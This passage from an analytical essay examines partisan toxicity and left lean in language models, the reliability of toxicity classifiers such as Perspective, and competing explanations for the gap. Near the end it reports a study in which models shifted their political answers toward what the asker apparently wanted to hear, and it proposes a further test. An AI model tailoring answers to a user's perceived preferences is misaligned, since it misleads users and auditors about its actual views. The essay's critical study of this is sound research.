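In the sample, GPT-4.1 undercounted incivility by almost the same amount for the radical right and social democrats, so the measured difference between these two party families is about right. Törnberg and Chueri nevertheless conclude that their results understate how uncivil the radical right is compared with other parties. The model undercounted conservatives' incivility less, which would make them look about three points ruder relative to social democrats, but with roughly 300 tweets from each family, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The sample contained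 unusually many borderline tweets, so errors should be rarer across the full collection.

The choice of classifier changed one of their political findings, that the economic right is less civil. With GPT-4.1's ratings, a party one standard deviation further to the economic right had 15 per cent higher odds of severe incivility (95 per cent interval: 3 to 28 per cent). With Perspective's scores, the figure was 4 per cent, and the interval ran from −3 to 10 per cent, so there may be no difference. Both classifiers showed the association with populism. The two analyses aren't perfectly comparable, because one used the share of very uncivil tweets and the other used average toxicity.

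*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that Perspective's scores for tweets correlated at 0.85 with those of Detoxify and at 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation tool. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it probably shares some errors with Perspective. A correlation of 0.72 means that Perspective's and OpenAI's scores share only about half of their variation. The two tools could easily give different results for a gap as small as the 0.02 that Deshpande and colleagues found between ChatGPT's Republican and Democratic personas.

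Estimates of Perspective's accuracy vary widely. *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter* (2025) cites a test on Twitter data in which it was 95 per cent accurate at a threshold of 0.6. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Gervais and colleagues on congressional tweets in which its F1 score for detecting incivility never exceeded 0.33. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a tool finds most of the uncivil tweets and raises few false alarms.

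Both results could be correct even for similar data. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tweets are uncivil and a tool flags 50 tweets, of which only 17 are uncivil. Its F1 is 0.34, yet it labels 934 tweets correctly because most are civil and unflagged. A tool that never flagged anything would label 950 correctly. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier finds abuse in mostly civil text.

Some of Perspective's errors would also affect people and models differently. Hartmann and colleagues report that it over-flags African American English as toxic. Most Black voters in the United States support the Democrats, so this error may raise real Democrats' scores. A model that played Democrats in standard English would avoid the error, and its portrayal would look less exaggerated than it is. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which covers an ordinary tweet but only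 the opening of a chatbot's essay, so it would miss any abuse later in the essay.

Developers have used Perspective both to filter pretraining data and to evaluate models. If Perspective misses one party's insults during filtering, they stay in the training data and the model can learn them. Perspective then misses the same insults in the model's outputs, so a real toxicity gap could go undetected.

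### Replacing Perspective

Perspective is in its last month. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests in February 2026 and isn't directly helping users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but they won't be able to use Perspective to score a new model's output.

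None of the available replacements is clearly better for political comparisons. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation tool without changing the tool's name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two downloadable models, use a definition of abuse that the user writes into the prompt, so two research teams can measure different things with the same model. Researchers can also use a chatbot as the judge, but Civelli and colleagues found that a political persona in the prompt changed which attacks a model flagged.

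Hartmann and colleagues recommend human ratings where possible, or calibrated downloadable classifiers reported alongside them. For political research, recruiting raters from both parties and publishing each party's ratings separately would also help. A toxicity gap that appeared in only one party's ratings would be weak evidence about the model.

### Does the gap mirror real speech?

Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) introduced their study of seven prominent models by noting that the causes of models' liberal orientation remain unclear. Most debate about causes concerns political lean, and what explains lean may not explain toxicity.

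The simplest explanation of a toxicity gap is that the model mirrors its training text, as the pretraining penalty encourages it to do. Evidence from human posts and comments makes this unlikely to explain a large gap that always runs in the same direction. Singh and colleagues found Republican-leaning posts on X very slightly more toxic than Democratic-leaning ones. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) found the opposite, with an average toxicity of 0.252 for people who commented only on liberal channels and 0.215 for those who commented only on conservative ones.

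A model that mirrored both X and YouTube would be slightly ruder as a Republican when writing posts for X and slightly ruder as a Democrat when writing YouTube comments. It would be evidence against mirroring if the toxicity gap between the two personas stayed the same on every platform and subject, or if a base model's gap were much larger than the one in its training text.

### Do developers create it?

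Developers' choices are another possible cause. Meta has acknowledged that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics and said it aims to remove the bias from its own. Hall argued in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that until better measures exist, technology executives are in effect deciding the ideological direction of their models.

The differences between companies in the survey fit this explanation. OpenAI and Google probably train on much of the same public web text, yet people perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models. But neither company publishes its training data, so differences in that data could also explain some of the gap.

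If a base model and the chatbot made from it had the same toxicity gap, post-training couldn't be the cause. Developers could still have caused it by filtering the pretraining text. To rule that out, researchers would have to train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, and find the same gap in both.

### Does harmlessness training favour the left?

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a left-wing lean follows from the aims of post-training. Developers generally want their models to be helpful, harmless and honest. In his view, training a model to be harmless means teaching it to avoid harm, include everyone and treat people fairly, values that liberals emphasise. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, but developers' guidelines don't require models to honour these.

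Hagendorff argues that honesty has a similar effect, because an honest model follows the scientific consensus, and people on the far right more often deny climate change and the effectiveness of vaccines. He cites Fulay and colleagues, who found that training models to be more truthful increased their left-wing lean. He concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against alignment itself, and that neutrality is neither feasible nor desirable.

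The part about honesty is more convincing. If one party's supporters make more false claims about vaccines, a model that corrects every false claim will correct those supporters more often, even though it treats both parties equally.

The claim that harmlessness must favour the left is less convincing, because both sides of many disputes appeal to harm. Opponents of the death penalty point to the person executed, and supporters point to future victims whom deterrence might save. A developer has to decide which harms count and how much, and another developer could decide differently. Where that decision causes a political lean, the lean isn't inevitable.

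The survey also casts doubt on Hagendorff's claim. Google trains its models to avoid harm too, yet on average people couldn't distinguish their slant from neutral. Simply asking other models to be neutral made them seem less slanted, and people judged the answers to be better. Hagendorff could reply that readers may mistake false balance for neutrality. That would be a good reply on climate science but a weaker one on school vouchers, where much of the disagreement is about values.

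He also states that political biases seem to enter during post-training rather than from the pretraining data. But Ceron and colleagues found that open base models already leaned left, like their pretraining corpora, so harmlessness training can't be the only source of the bias.

Hagendorff's argument is about political lean and doesn't address whether models are ruder when they speak for one side. If harmlessness training treats more right-wing than left-wing speech as harmful, models should refuse to speak for the right more often, as Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini did in the British election study by Williams and colleagues. More refusals would usually lower the measured toxicity of right-wing personas, so the argument doesn't explain why a model would be ruder when speaking as a Republican.

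A model that did well on tests of harmlessness and honesty without leaning left would refute the claim that such a lean is inevitable. The version of Qwen3-14B that Phan and colleagues trained to treat both sides alike could be such a model, if it also does well on those tests.

### Is the model adapting to the person asking?

Models tend to agree with their users, so a test of political lean may partly measure which answers the tester seems to want. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models standard political questionnaires, then repeated the questions with an opening such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to those of real Democrats than to those of real Republicans, on the 500 questions that divide the parties most.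 The last column comes from 30 of the most divisive questions, on which the models also had to state which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across models) | Model expects the asker to want the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative opening moved the models' answers eight times as far as the progressive one, on a measure of how closely they matched each party's. When asked to describe an unidentified questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 per cent of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models respond as if such a person wants left-leaning answers. They accept that the models lean left in the usual tests, but argue that this isn't a fixed property of the model.

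The eightfold difference doesn't show that the models are adapting when no asker is identified. Suppose opinions run from 0 (left) to 100 (right), progressives are at 20, conservatives are at 80, and a model's default position is 25. If it moves 60 per cent of the way towards whoever is asking, it shifts 3 points for a progressive and 33 for a conservative. The second shift is 11 times as large, even though the model moves the same proportion of the way towards each and has a real lean of its own. The models' statements about what the asker wants are ambiguous too, since they may reflect the answer the model rates as correct.

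The experiment provides strong evidence that a single test can't establish how a model will behave with real users. It also weakens Hagendorff's case, because all six models had gone through post-training and still gave mostly Republican answers to a conservative. The study's own explanation would be doubtful if the models' political lean were just as strong in text with no obvious asker, such as a short story about a town council.

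Törnberg and Schimmel didn't measure toxicity, but a similar experiment could. A researcher could ask a model to write as an angry Republican and as an angry Democrat, first for a university study, then for a Republican campaign and then for a Democratic one. If the toxicity gap changed with the client, some of it would come from the model adapting its output to the client's likely preferences. If the gap stayed the same, such adaptation would be an unlikely cause.
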